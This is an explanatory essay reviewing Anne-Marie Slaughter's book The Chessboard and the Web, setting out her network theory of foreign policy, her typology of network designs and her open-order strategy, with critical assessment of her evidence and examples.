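# Anne-Marie Slaughter's The Chessboard and the Web and the governance of technology through networks

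## The chessboard and the web as two views of world politics

In *The Chessboard and the Web* (2017), Anne-Marie Slaughter describes two ways of looking at world politics and asks foreign policy makers to use both. On the chessboard, separate states compete and bargain for advantage. In the web, people, firms, civic groups, criminals and parts of governments form overlapping networks that cross borders. Slaughter thinks diplomats have plenty of strategies for the chessboard and almost none for the web. She tries to supply some, which she calls strategies of connection, for deciding whom to connect, how, and for what purpose.

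Slaughter is an American international lawyer who taught at Harvard Law School and became dean of Princeton's public policy school in 2002. She left that post in 2009 to run policy planning at the State Department under Hillary Clinton. She was the first woman in that job and held it until 2011. She led New America, a Washington think tank, from September 2013 to June 2026 and remains a senior advisor there, according to Princeton University's *Biography*. She will become dean of the London School of Economics' School of Public Policy in February 2027, according to LSE's *Anne-Marie Slaughter appointed new Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2026).

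The book grew out of the Henry L. Stimson Lectures at Yale. According to her acknowledgments, Slaughter was invited in 2013 and gave the lectures in November 2015, though some reviewers date them to 2013. The Yale Daily News reported the series title as "The Strategy of Connection", which echoes the title of the book she takes as her model.

### Schelling's games and the case for a new theory

That model is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a Cold War classic by the economist Thomas Schelling. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Schelling argued that hardly any real conflict is a zero-sum game like chess, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Even bitter enemies usually share an interest in avoiding mutual ruin, so most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, and "winning" means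 doing well by one's own values rather than beating the other side.

Slaughter credits Schelling with showing officials how to work out which game the two superpowers were playing at a given moment, and she picks out three:

- In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the worst result comes if neither does.
- In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag makes sense only for a hunter who trusts the other to do the same.
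- In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners under separate questioning would do better if both kept silent than if both informed, yet each does better by informing, whatever the other does.

The grouping of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt is Slaughter's own. Only the prisoner's dilemma has an entry in Schelling's index, though he analysed threats and mutual distrust at length.

The right policy depends on which game states are playing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for Schelling's Nobel prize, includes a game of war and peace with the structure of a stag hunt. If both states keep the peace, each gets 4. If both go to war, each gets 2. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its neighbour gets 0. A state that trusts its neighbour to keep the peace has no reason to attack, since it would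 get 3 instead of 4, so reassurance may be all that peace requires. In the Academy's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Trust is not enough here, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Something has to change the incentives, such as the prospect of meeting again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod later found that the simple rule of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move did well in repeated play. Chicken calls for a different approach, a credible commitment not to swerve.

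Slaughter argues that many of today's problems fit none of these games. They arise because people have too much connection, too little, or the wrong kind. A virus crosses the world in a week through airline hubs. In India in 2012, the failure of a few power stations on a highly centralised grid left 670 million people without electricity. Young people with no route to school or work attach themselves to violent causes instead. Officials typically respond to such problems by calling a conference, and they put far more effort into staging it than into choosing the participants or keeping them in touch afterwards. Slaughter wants officials to use network theory as Schelling used game theory.

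The parallel is attractive but needs two qualifications. The first is that network theory still uses game theory. In her second chapter, Slaughter reports the economist Sanjeev Goyal's finding that adding connections to a dense network can reduce the information available to each member, because people stop gathering it themselves when they can get it more easily from their neighbours. This is a familiar free-rider problem, which economists found using game theory. Networks determine who plays with whom and who knows what, but the players still have interests that can clash.

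The other qualification comes from Schelling himself, who wrote in a 1980 preface that he had hoped game theory might turn towards practical applications, but now thought that hope mistaken. Even the most elementary theory got little explicit use in journals for policy makers, and one editor had made him delete some two-by-two tables for fear of intimidating readers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, however, credits him with a profound impact on military theorists and practitioners, while conceding that secrecy makes the exact effect hard to judge. Officials probably took from game theory a way of thinking, above all the idea that enemies can have interests in common, and not much of the mathematics. Network theory could help diplomacy a good deal in the same way, but that is a more modest ambition than a science of connection.

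### Two maps and two sets of assumptions

Slaughter introduces the contrast with two maps. The ordinary political map, which shows borders and capitals, represents the chessboard view, while a map of the world at night, which shows the lights of cities and roads stretching across borders, represents the web view. She also used these maps to open *How to Succeed in the Networked World* (2016), a *Foreign Affairs* essay adapted from the book.

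The third chapter turns this picture into a list of opposed assumptions. The main ones, paraphrased, are these:

| | Chessboard | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | States, each treated as a single actor | People, and the groups they form |
| Natural condition | Standing apart | Being tied to others |
| Source of power | What an actor has, such as arms or wealth | The relationships an actor has |
| Sovereignty | Freedom to be left alone | Taking part in international bodies and networks |
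| Human nature | Self-interested | Sociable |
| Means of influence | Coercion | Engagement |

"Chessboard" is a slightly awkward label for the left-hand column, because Schelling's achievement was to show that superpower rivalry was not like chess. Slaughter uses the word for all dealings between states as separate units, including cooperation.

The row on human nature has the largest consequences for policy. In Slaughter's account, the chess player assumes that people calculate costs and benefits and pictures states the same way, while the networker assumes that people want to belong for its own sake. If the networker is right, rewards, monitoring and punishment will often work less well than a shared identity or a common purpose. Slaughter draws on social psychologists such as Susan Fiske, but she does not claim that everyone is like this. People mix selfishness and sociability in every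 proportion, and she objects to assuming only selfishness.

Still, each column of the table groups traits that don't always occur together. Slaughter's own web contains arms traffickers, money launderers and terrorists, and a drug cartel is a network that runs largely on calculation and coercion. Sociability doesn't make people benign, either. Slaughter repeats the journalist Fareed Zakaria's point that the man behind the Oklahoma City bombing had bowled in a league with people who shared his belief in conspiracy theories. It seems better to read the table as describing two pure types than as sorting the world's actors into two kinds. The claim that power can come from relationships still holds, since it applies to selfish actors as well as sociable ones.

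### What Keohane and Nye had already described

Slaughter acknowledges that the web view predates her book. As a Princeton sophomore in 1977, she read *Power and Interdependence*, a new book by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. When she reread it decades later, she found both the chessboard and the web in it. Keohane and Nye contrasted the traditional picture of power politics with what they called complex interdependence. In the traditional picture, states are the dominant actors, force is a usable tool, and military questions outrank all others. Under complex interdependence, other actors matter alongside states, issues have no fixed ranking, and force is not a realistic option. Complex interdependence described relations among rich democracies, not the whole world.

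Slaughter had developed part of this view in *A New World Order* (2004), which argued that the state was "disaggregating": regulators, judges and, to a lesser extent, legislators were dealing directly with their foreign counterparts instead of going through the foreign ministry. Examples include the Basel Committee of central bankers and an email list connecting supreme court judges around the world. In an interview for Five Books' *The best books on 21st Century Foreign Policy*, Slaughter compared twentieth-century states to opaque, solid billiard balls that touched only at the surface. States now interact through their parts, and the European Union takes this furthest. According to a summary of a talk by Slaughter in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation with Anne-Marie Slaughter*, when a country joins the EU, its departments connect to their EU counterparts.

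Slaughter finds little advice in this literature. Keohane and Nye asked how states could reach cooperative solutions, and their answer was international institutions. That led to a large body of work on designing institutions, but none on designing networks. Later scholars did study networks, mostly to describe them or to explain what states do. In a note, Slaughter names Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink as exceptions, because their 1998 book on campaigning networks offers prescriptions as well as description. She also found officials already building networks. The American embassy in London had an Office of Network Engagement, and in 2016 the US defence secretary, Ash Carter, called for Asia-Pacific militaries to form a "principled security network". Her claim to novelty is therefore fairly narrow: nobody had a systematic account of which network to build for which job. She attempts one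 in the middle chapters of her book, which sort networks by whether they serve resilience, a defined task or growth in scale.

### A small vocabulary

Slaughter's second chapter contains most of the terms needed to design networks. Suppose four officials in one country's health ministry all know one another, and so do four in another country's ministry. The only connection between the two groups is a doctor who knows one official in each. Each person is a node, and each acquaintance is a link. A node's degree is the number of links it has. The doctor has a degree of two, the two officials who know the doctor have a degree of four, and the other six officials have a degree of three.

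By that measure the doctor is the least connected of the nine. But a warning about an outbreak can get from one ministry to the other only through the doctor. Betweenness measures this kind of position by counting how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. The doctor lies between sixteen pairs of people, the doctor's two contacts between fifteen pairs each, and the other six officials between none. Slaughter compares this position to a trading post where two rivers meet. The example also shows the value of what sociologists call weak ties. Close colleagues mostly know the same things, so they tend to get news from acquaintances in other circles. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1973 that people looking for work were more likely to find it through such acquaintances.

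A hub is a node with many more links than most others in its network. If the doctor knew all eight officials and none of them knew each other, the doctor would be a hub with a degree of eight, and everyone else would have a degree of one. The physicist Albert-László Barabási found that many large networks, including the World Wide Web, have a few enormous hubs and a great many nodes with hardly any links. In these scale-free networks, the number of nodes with a given number of links falls off as a power of that number. If the power is minus two, then for every hundred nodes with ten links there will be about one with a hundred. Scale-free networks withstand random failures well because those failures mostly hit minor nodes, but an attack on a few of the biggest hubs can bring the whole network down.

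Slaughter borrows the physicist Fritjof Capra's idea that a network exists only while something is flowing through it. Lines on a chart show only who could influence whom.

### Using both views at once

Slaughter wants policy makers to hold the two views together, as the brain combines what two eyes see into one image with depth, because each view hides something. From the chessboard view, the United States could reasonably conclude in 2011 and 2012 that Syria's civil war did not affect its main interests. She argues that watching the Syrian people instead of the Syrian state would have suggested otherwise, because people under bombardment either fight or flee. Some eleven million fled their homes, and the arrival of at least a million in Europe contributed to the rise of right-wing parties there and, in her telling, to Britain's vote to leave the European Union. She admits that this is easier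 to see in hindsight, and that the answers in Syria were still not easy.

The two kinds of strategy also depend on each other. Building commercial and educational ties with Iranians, for example, became possible only after traditional diplomatic negotiation. According to the Yale Daily News, Slaughter said at Yale that chessboard policies are quick to enact, while web policies are slow to produce results. She has never thought that networks could replace force, and in the Five Books interview she says the world still needs states that can coerce those who refuse to follow the rules.

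The book opens with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China and forty-nine other countries founded in June 2015. Washington saw the bank as a rival to the Asian Development Bank, which the United States had helped create, and urged its allies to stay out. But Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea followed, while Japan and Canada held back. On the chessboard, this was a plain defeat for the United States, which Slaughter scores as China 1, United States 0.

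She then considers the bank from the web view. On this view, more investment in infrastructure is good for the people who will use it, whoever pays. The real danger was that the money would enrich corrupt governments, so the sensible aim was to influence the bank's rules. Because influence requires connection, Washington should have encouraged its friends to sign up. Through them it would have learned how the bank worked and gained a say in how it developed. Slaughter adds that such indirect influence is often more effective than joining.

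The allies joined the bank anyway, so part of Slaughter's experiment took place and her conclusion can be partly tested. Gabusi's *Global standards in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* notes that seventeen European states became founding members. Germany shared some of Washington's worries and hoped to turn the bank into a true international institution from the inside, according to *A German view of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The same piece puts the Europeans' combined share of the votes at 20 per cent, against China's 27, and judges this enough for considerable influence. But the bank's charter requires three-quarters of the votes for the most important decisions, so only China's share is large enough to block them without other members' votes.

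This supports the idea that allies inside the bank had some influence, but it does not show that Washington would have had any through them. The allies would have had to press for what Washington wanted because Washington wanted it, and they had just turned down its request to stay out of the bank. Britain, which has some of the closest ties to the United States of any country, led the way in, and its prime minister cited Britain's trade with China as the reason. Connections did produce influence in this case, but Beijing seems to have had a good part of it.

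Slaughter can reasonably reply that Washington asked for the wrong thing. The Europeans would have been much more receptive to a request to insist on clean lending than to a request to stay out, since they wanted clean lending too. But then they would have insisted on it without being asked, so American influence would deserve less credit. Her other claim, that allies inside the bank would have told Washington more about how it worked, seems safer because it requires much less of them. Encouraging the allies to join would also have spared the United States a public defeat, which is a good argument for her policy, though it relies on the chessboard view of world politics.

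## Building networks for resilience, tasks and scale

In the middle chapters of the book, Slaughter sets out a four-step method for designing networks: naming the problem, choosing a structure that fits it, choosing the members, and keeping something flowing between them.

### The star, the hub and the mesh

Slaughter bases her network structures on the work of Paul Baran, a researcher at RAND, an American research institute. In 1964 Baran compared three layouts in search of a communications system that could survive a nuclear attack. Slaughter calls them the star, the hub and the mesh. In the star, every node links only to one centre. In the hub, several local centres serve their own nodes and link to each other. In the mesh, nodes link to their neighbours and there is no centre.

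Suppose ten offices need to stay in touch. A star network takes nine links, one from the centre to each of the others, but if an attacker destroys the centre, the other nine offices can no longer reach one another. If every office has a direct line to every other, the network takes 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2), but it can lose any office and leave the other nine in touch. For a hundred offices, a star takes 99 links and full connection takes 4,950. Resilience requires extra links, and full connection requires far more of them as a network grows.

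Most meshes have far fewer links than full connection would require. Ten offices in a ring need only ten links, one more than in a star, and the ring stays connected if any one office is lost, though it may split if two are. How many links to build therefore depends on a guess about how much damage to expect.

A mesh also spreads whatever gets into it, and Slaughter warns that nobody can seal one off against a virus the way they could a star or a hub. These labels can be hard to apply, even to her own example. She writes that the internet evolved as a mesh, and on the next page she counts it among the networks that depend on a few big hubs. Both descriptions may be right for different parts of the internet, but someone defending it would need to know which part they were defending.

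She builds nine kinds of network from these shapes:

| | Job | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Resilience** | | |
| Defence | Withstand an attack | Mesh |
| Response | Move information in an emergency | Layers of hubs |
| Stabilisation | Help a government or community recover | Small peer groups, or a varied civic web |
| **Task** | | |
| Cooperation | Do a set job in a set way | Tight core, loose edge |
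| Collaboration | Do a set job, working out how along the way | Teams with links between them |
| Innovation | Find new ideas for a general goal | Sponsor at the centre, small groups around it |
| **Scale** | | |
| Replication | Copy what works | Independent groups with a shared template |
| Coordination | Align existing efforts | Star with a secretariat |
| Cumulation | Combine many small contributions | Star with some hierarchy at the centre |

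The boundaries between these types of network are loose. Slaughter says in a note that response networks could equally count as task networks, and she calls Wikipedia a coordination network while discussing cumulation.

### Withstanding shocks and recovering from them

Ecologists find that resilient systems have diversity, so that some members survive what kills others; modularity, so that damage in one part stays there; and redundancy, so that spares can replace what is lost. Slaughter applies these ideas to people. When the Egyptian government blocked 93 per cent of the country's internet traffic during the 2011 uprising, protesters switched to landlines, ham radio and dial-up. Their varied means of communication made this possible.

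To disperse targets for defence, Slaughter proposes that Ukraine and other countries with aggressive neighbours build a mesh of small roads, factories, airstrips and bases across their border regions, so that infiltrators could seize a few points but not the whole area. She concedes that dispersal costs more than concentration and runs against the economic forces that produce big cities. She had in mind soldiers without insignia, so the larger war that Russia began with armoured columns in February 2022 is not really a test of the idea.

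Big teaching hospitals draw patients from everywhere, which makes them transmission points for a deadly virus. Slaughter would build a parallel system of separate infectious-disease units that could run all the time or open when a virus appeared. She calls this a distributed network, but much of its benefit comes from keeping patients in one unit away from patients in another. Doctors in those units still need to exchange news constantly, so the units belong to two networks, one that carries patients and germs and one that carries information. Slaughter says the trick is to find the right balance between more connections and fewer. It seems better to treat the two networks separately, cutting links between patients while adding them between doctors.

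In a sudden disaster, people need information before almost anything else. Slaughter's response network has scouts, who are people on the spot with phones; aggregators, who compare reports and put them on a map; and curators, who decide what rescuers, families and the public need to know. A single national centre would be swamped. On 11 September 2001 it would have had to deal with New York, the Pentagon and the crash in Pennsylvania at once. She therefore wants a layered network in which people within a district can all reach one another, each district has its own centre, and the district centres report upwards. Someone under a collapsed building can then call a neighbour with a shovel while the same message goes up the chain.

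Slaughter's main example is Mission 4636, which followed the Haiti earthquake of 2010. The State Department approached phone companies about a four-digit number that any Haitian could text with a report. Programmers from a nonprofit built the system to receive the messages. Volunteers at Tufts University then mapped the distress calls with Ushahidi, software first written to track violence after Kenya's 2007 election. The coordinates went to UN responders, the US Coast Guard and, through a personal contact, the Marines.

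This impressive story supports the case for improvisation at least as well as the case for design, because the groups came together spontaneously. Slaughter told Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, that you can't just build a network in a crisis, yet these people more or less did. American governors also improvised during the coronavirus pandemic, forming regional task forces and buying ventilators together while the federal government dithered, according to WITA's *Opening Up the Order*. Slaughter concludes from Haiti that planners should publicise emergency numbers and line up contacts in advance, which is good advice whether or not the layered structure is the best one.

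Stabilisation networks are for governments that need longer-term help. After the Berlin Wall fell, many American aid programmes sent consultants who gave two weeks of advice and left. Slaughter would instead put officials into lasting peer groups, which she calls pods. She imagines Ukraine's finance minister joining about ten EU finance ministers, a senior US Treasury official and perhaps a Canadian, Japanese or Australian member. The group would meet two or three times a year. Between meetings, a respected former minister or central banker would be paid to stay in touch with members, introduce people and set up smaller groups.

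In more than a hundred experiments on social dilemmas, cooperation nearly doubled when players could talk face to face, even if they didn't like each other. But unlike ministers, these players did not have to answer to voters. Slaughter also cites work at MIT that ties trust to how often people interact directly. Two or three meetings a year is not very often, so the network depends heavily on its paid leader. Ministers also lose their jobs, so a group of senior civil servants might well last longer.

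Her best evidence on communities is Sean Safford's comparison of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and Youngstown, Ohio, two steel towns that faced the same economic crisis. Both had plenty of clubs and charities. In Youngstown the civic and business networks largely overlapped, and the members of the Garden Club were mostly wives of the struggling businessmen. In Allentown the most important business leader put his civic effort into the Boy Scouts, which connected him to people of other classes. When the steel industry foundered, Allentown still had people who could bring different groups together, and it recovered better. The variety of the connections seems to have mattered, not their number.

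Safford's study offers a plausible mechanism, but the two towns differ in many ways. Allentown, for instance, is much closer to New York and Philadelphia. It is also a big step from explaining one town's recovery to producing another's. Slaughter suggests starting with "affiliation networks", such as sports teams, hobby groups and congregations, and adding a few links between them. A reviewer in Business Standard quoted this passage when wishing for more concrete examples.

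Slaughter would also use the principle of structural balance in divided societies. It holds that a triangle of relationships is stable when two friends share an enemy and unstable when one person's two friends hate each other. The political scientist Zeev Maoz found more conflict among states when their relations were out of balance. The principle is useful for spotting trouble, but a designer who followed it too literally could stabilise a network by giving its members a common enemy.

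### Getting a job done together

Slaughter sorts task networks by how much the organisers know at the start. Cooperation suits a job whose method everyone already understands. When the parties are adversaries, she recommends a core of people who all know one another, surrounded by others who may refuse to cooperate. In research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, core players tolerated defectors at the edge as long as they could count on the rest of the core.

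She sees this pattern in the Iran nuclear talks. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, spent more time with the Iranian foreign minister, Javad Zarif, than with any other foreign dignitary, and each side had hardliners who opposed a deal. The relationship outlasted the talks, and when Iran captured an American patrol boat, Kerry called Zarif and the sailors were free in less than a day. But in 2018, after a change of government, the United States left the agreement. The American hardliners had been at the edge of the negotiating network but had influence in American politics. A core of negotiators can survive defectors only while it has the backing of the people who could replace it.

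Slaughter would create many more such cores, and she thinks their members should take on something controversial. A round table of Chinese and Japanese executives would achieve little. Asking them to design a campaign to sell each country's products in the other would work better, because they would grow closer as they defended their agreement against critics at home. The idea is appealing, but she gives no example of anyone trying it.

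More connection between parties can help or hurt. Actions are strategic complements if each party is more likely to act when its neighbours do. For example, a port gains more from electronic customs forms if the ports it trades with use them too. Actions are strategic substitutes if each party is less likely to act when its neighbours do. Suppose a village builds a flood-warning station only if no village linked to it has one already. Two unlinked villages will each build one. If they are linked, only one of them will, so the link halves the number of contributions.

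With substitutes, an extra link can also have the opposite effect. Suppose six villages form two groups of three, and in each group a central village has the station and is linked to the other two. If the two central villages are then linked, one of them can close its station and rely on the other's. Its two neighbours have no link to the remaining station, so each builds its own, and the total rises from two to three. This is not obviously an improvement, since every village had a warning before and the villages now pay for an extra station, so counting acts of cooperation can be a poor way to judge a network.

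On climate change, Slaughter cites evidence suggesting that national policy and transnational networks complement rather than replace each other. Liliana Andonova, Thomas Hale and Charles Roger examined 14,000 instances of participation in international climate governance and found that cities, companies and civic groups were more likely to join international climate networks if their country had strong climate policies. This is among the best evidence in these chapters, but voters who care about the climate could be responsible for both the policies and the participation, and joining a network does not necessarily cut emissions.

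Collaboration is for jobs whose method has to change along the way. In 2004 General Stanley McChrystal commanded the American special operations task force fighting al-Qaeda in Iraq. His force was a hierarchy, while al-Qaeda was a quick and adaptable network. Its small teams worked well internally but looked down on everyone else. McChrystal's answer was a "team of teams", in which everyone knew someone on every other team. For 400 people in twenty teams of twenty, having everyone know everyone would take 79,800 relationships, while having each person know their whole team and one person on each of the others would take 7,600.

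McChrystal also opened up the daily intelligence briefing. Nearly 7,000 people took part for more than two hours a day, and anyone could speak. Because junior staff heard how their commanders reasoned, McChrystal could let them make more decisions themselves. The briefing took some 14,000 hours of staff time a day, which a military command at war may be able to spare but a foreign ministry probably can't. This account comes from *Team of Teams*, a book by McChrystal and his colleagues, who were not neutral. Al-Qaeda in Iraq suffered heavy losses in the following years, but the United States also sent more troops and many Sunni tribes turned against the group, so it is hard to say how much the network contributed.

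Innovation networks put a sponsor at the centre and draw in ideas from outside. Procter & Gamble and Eli Lilly send research problems to Innocentive, a platform where outsiders propose solutions. Slaughter advises governments to ask narrow questions, such as how to curb illegal fishing rather than how to save the oceans. She admits that the best size and density for such a network are open questions. Designers need findings that link a network's structure to its results, as one does for open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and alter. More centralised groups of developers fixed more bugs, while more decentralised groups added more features.

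### Making small things large

A replication network spreads a solution that works in one village to many more, through a template that anyone can use without waiting for orders. In Alcoholics Anonymous, the classic case, anyone can start a chapter by following the twelve steps. TEDx, which licenses local versions of the TED conferences, produced some ten thousand events after 2009. Otpor, the student movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000, also became a template. The investor Peter Ackerman spread its methods through seminars, a film and a video game, and activists in Georgia, Tunisia and Egypt adopted them.

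A replication network copies only what is in its template. Egypt's protesters, for example, removed a president but soon had another authoritarian government. Slaughter also told Knowledge at Wharton that the method works for anyone, and described Islamic State's online instructions for murder as a replication network.

Ideas spread under similar conditions. The sociologist Duncan Watts assumes that people change their behaviour once a large enough share of their contacts has done so. Slaughter imagines a cautious professional in Kyiv during the 2014 uprising who has ten friends at the protests. He may join if he has fifteen friends, because two-thirds of them are protesting, but he stays at home if he has fifty, because only a fifth are. Extra connections can therefore slow the spread of an idea, even when people are inclined to copy each other.

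From this she derives her most ambitious proposal, for Muslim countries. She would use data on who trusts whom to form small groups around influential people who favour equality and the rule of law, and then connect the groups loosely. She concedes that there is a large gap between the theory and practical action. The proposal is also politically risky, because if a foreign government assembled such groups, the local authorities could call the members foreign agents, with some reason. The closest thing to a trial was a Google project that steered people searching for extremist material towards videos rebutting it. It drew 300,000 people in two months, but that figure doesn't measure whether the videos changed their beliefs.

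Coordination networks bring together organisations that already work on the same problem. The best example is Gavi, the vaccine alliance founded in 2000. The Gates Foundation provides money, drug companies develop vaccines, the World Health Organization regulates their quality, and civic groups help deliver them. By combining demand from many poor countries, Gavi makes it worthwhile to develop vaccines that no one country could pay for. It had immunised more than 500 million children when Slaughter wrote. Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, and the money surely mattered as much as the network's structure, but in this case at least the network does something its members could not do separately.

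A cumulation network divides a huge job into small pieces and combines the results, as Wikipedia and the Linux operating system do. The term comes from a section heading in this chapter, and Slaughter used it again in 2023. She thinks contributors should have only weak ties to one another, because a close-knit group loses the benefit of independent judgement. The centre needs a little hierarchy to check quality and settle disputes, and even Wikipedia has a foundation with paid staff.

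### How far the evidence goes

Most of the organisations in these chapters are successes, and Slaughter fitted them into her categories afterwards. She covers Wikipedia but not the failed online encyclopedias that had much the same structure, so readers can't tell how often the structure works. She does mention one government effort that stalled, a 2010 State Department programme to connect entrepreneurs in the Middle East with mentors and investors. It began well in Egypt and North Africa but never got full funding or the support of traditional diplomats, and even a well-designed network can fail without such backing.

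The New Republic's *Anne-Marie Slaughter Tries to Make Sense of the New Global Order* (2017) credits her with a range of useful insights, but points out that even carefully built networks face the problem of collective action. Slaughter herself calls her categories a starting point and admits that nobody yet knows how to test such networks or improve them. Some tests would be fairly inexpensive. For example, an aid agency that trains foreign judges could randomly assign half of them to lasting peer groups and the rest to ordinary courses, then compare the results a few years later.

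The best-established research Slaughter uses is Elinor Ostrom's, which won a Nobel Prize. The standard theory held that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government restrains them. Ostrom looked at hundreds of real cases and found that irrigation systems run by farmers performed better than those run by governments. The farmers could talk to each other, so they made rules and settled disputes. Slaughter takes this as support for networks over hierarchies, which is fair. But the farmers built their own arrangements for a resource they depended on, whereas a foreign ministry that designs a network for people in another country is more like a government running an irrigation system.

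Slaughter warns that network engineering, like any other social engineering, can have unintended consequences and even cause disasters. She recommends mapping the civic ties people already have and building on those instead of importing new ones. If officials took that seriously, they would probably design fewer networks than she proposes and spend more time finding out which ones already exist.

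## Power in networks, the open order and the reviewers' verdicts

Officials who have found or built a useful network still have to get something done through it, usually without being able to give its members orders. The rest of Slaughter's book is about how people exercise power in networks and the foreign policy she thinks the United States should adopt as a result.

### Power over and power with

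Slaughter begins with the usual definition of power, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes three forms of it, which she illustrates with a parent getting a child to go to summer camp. The parent can order the child to go, offer a choice between computer camp and sports camp, or appeal to the family's belief in learning new skills. Slaughter calls all three forms "power over", and she thinks most writers on networks have considered only this kind of power.

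"Power with" is the ability of many people to do together what none of them could do alone. A mayor can propose a budget, dismiss officials and call out the police. No member of a mob can do any of these things, but the mob can topple the mayor. Slaughter takes the term from Mary Parker Follett, a management theorist of the 1920s who wanted factory workers to share in decisions. She finds the same idea in the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that power appears when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. If Arendt is right, nobody can store this power for later, and a leader can only channel it while it lasts.

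To its members, the mob has "power with", but the mayor experiences it as "power over". The first term seems to describe how a group becomes able to act, and the second what it then does to other people. Allies who agree on sanctions, for example, have power with one another and power over their target. Power with is therefore not necessarily gentle, and Slaughter includes Islamic State among the groups that use it.

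Joining a mob is also risky, and everyone who dislikes the mayor benefits from the mayor's fall, including those who stayed at home. This is the collective action problem that The New Republic raised about networks in general. Slaughter's best answer comes from Egypt in 2011, where the activist Wael Ghonim ran a Facebook page that showed tens of thousands of people how many others shared their anger. That is enough if protesting is a stag hunt, where people want to join as long as enough others do, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where they would rather let others take the risk.

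### Power from position

Inside an existing network, Slaughter says, power comes from the number, type and location of a node's connections. Switzerland gains influence from the number of its connections, by hosting peace talks and keeping many embassies. Singapore gains it from betweenness, its position on the routes between others, since it sits beside a strait that she says carries 40 per cent of the world's trade. The European Union acts as a broker by offering countries access to its market if they adopt its standards.

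Whom a person's contacts know also matters. Eigenvector centrality measures this by giving each node a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores. Suppose five people stand in a line and each knows only the people next to them. The three in the middle each have two contacts. But if the people at the ends score 1, the second and fourth score about 1.73 and the person in the centre scores 2, because both of that person's contacts have two contacts.

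Slaughter was herself a node in one of her examples. In November 2011, police in Cairo arrested and beat the Egyptian-American blogger Mona Eltahawy, who managed to tweet that she was in the Interior Ministry. Twenty-one minutes later, a journalist at National Public Radio alerted Slaughter, who had left the State Department that year. She emailed former colleagues, heard back within five minutes and told the public that the US embassy was working on the case. Eltahawy was free a few hours later. She had two broken bones and said she had been sexually assaulted. Slaughter tells the story to show how fast information moves through a flat network. But the network was useful largely because it reached an embassy and because Slaughter linked Twitter users to State Department officials, and a prisoner without such a connection would have had much less help.

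Nodes at the edge of a network can have power too, because they can threaten to leave. Suppose 10,000 banks use one messaging system. A bank that leaves alone loses 9,999 contacts, while the system loses one member. If 3,000 banks leave together and set up their own system, each can still reach 2,999 others, and the old system loses 30 per cent of its members. The threat is therefore most credible from a group whose members deal mainly with each other. Slaughter's example is China, which can cut its citizens off from American platforms with relatively little protest because most of their ties are to other people in China.

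In her chapter on leadership, Slaughter lists five tasks for leaders who lack the power to command: clarifying the group's goals, curating its membership, connecting members, cultivating trust between them and catalysing action. Stanley McChrystal, the general behind the "team of teams", compares this to gardening. Slaughter also thinks that leaders who want to persuade others must be sincerely willing to change their own minds. That is good advice for the head of a charity, but harder to follow for a diplomat, who takes instructions from a government that may not have taken part in the discussion.

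### A strategy of openness

A grand strategy is a plan for using all of a state's instruments together to make it safe and prosperous. The most famous is containment, the American policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system failed. Slaughter proposes open order building as her grand strategy, which rests on open societies, open governments and an open international system. She sees the defining choice of the age as between open and closed, which she distinguishes from the choice between democracy and autocracy.

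She develops the idea in an argument with Joshua Cooper Ramo, whose book *The Seventh Sense* (2016) recommends what he calls hard gatekeeping. Ramo wants the United States to build secure, closed networks for trade, data and research, decide who may enter, and make them good enough that smaller countries want to join. Europe, Russia and China would build their own. Slaughter replies that the Chinese government would be delighted with this plan, and that it puts America's allies in the same category as its rivals.

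In Slaughter's open society, the government stops promising perfect safety and helps citizens protect themselves. She borrows a thought experiment from Stephen Flynn, an expert on resilience. If officials had told the public in August 2001 that al-Qaeda might use hijacked planes as missiles, passengers on the first planes might have fought back, as those on Flight 93 did after hearing about the earlier crashes. This is a good argument for telling people more, though governments receive many warnings and it is easier to pick out the right one afterwards.

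An open society also limits concentrated private power. Manor (2018), reviewing the book in *International Affairs*, says that Slaughter neglects privacy rights and seems to have an innate trust in social media companies. This is partly unfair, because she writes that data about the people belong to the people, expects digital rights to occupy much of this century's civil rights work, and welcomes the revival of antitrust law. But she gives little idea of how any of this will happen. She predicts that people will eventually catch up with the companies and demand a share of the value of their data, but doesn't say what would force the companies to pay. Manor's criticism applies better to the middle chapters, which treat Facebook and Twitter mostly as useful tools.

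Slaughter's model for open government is the Open Government Partnership, which the United States and seven other countries launched in 2011. Members promise transparency, public participation and accountability, and then commit to specific plans. By 2016 it had seventy members and more than 2,250 commitments. Because these are counts of promises, they show that openness was popular with governments but not how much more open those governments became.

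The third pillar would keep the United Nations, the World Bank and similar bodies but turn them into hubs to which other networks could "dock". For example, 103 countries belong to the Proliferation Security Initiative, which aims to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. India and others call it illegitimate, and Slaughter thinks a formal link to the UN would help to answer them. She also contrasts the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which trade officials drew up in private amid much suspicion, with the 2015 Paris climate talks, in which companies, campaigners and philanthropists took part. The openness of the Paris talks may have helped, but the agreement was probably also easier to accept because it let countries set their own targets, while the trade agreement would have bound its members.

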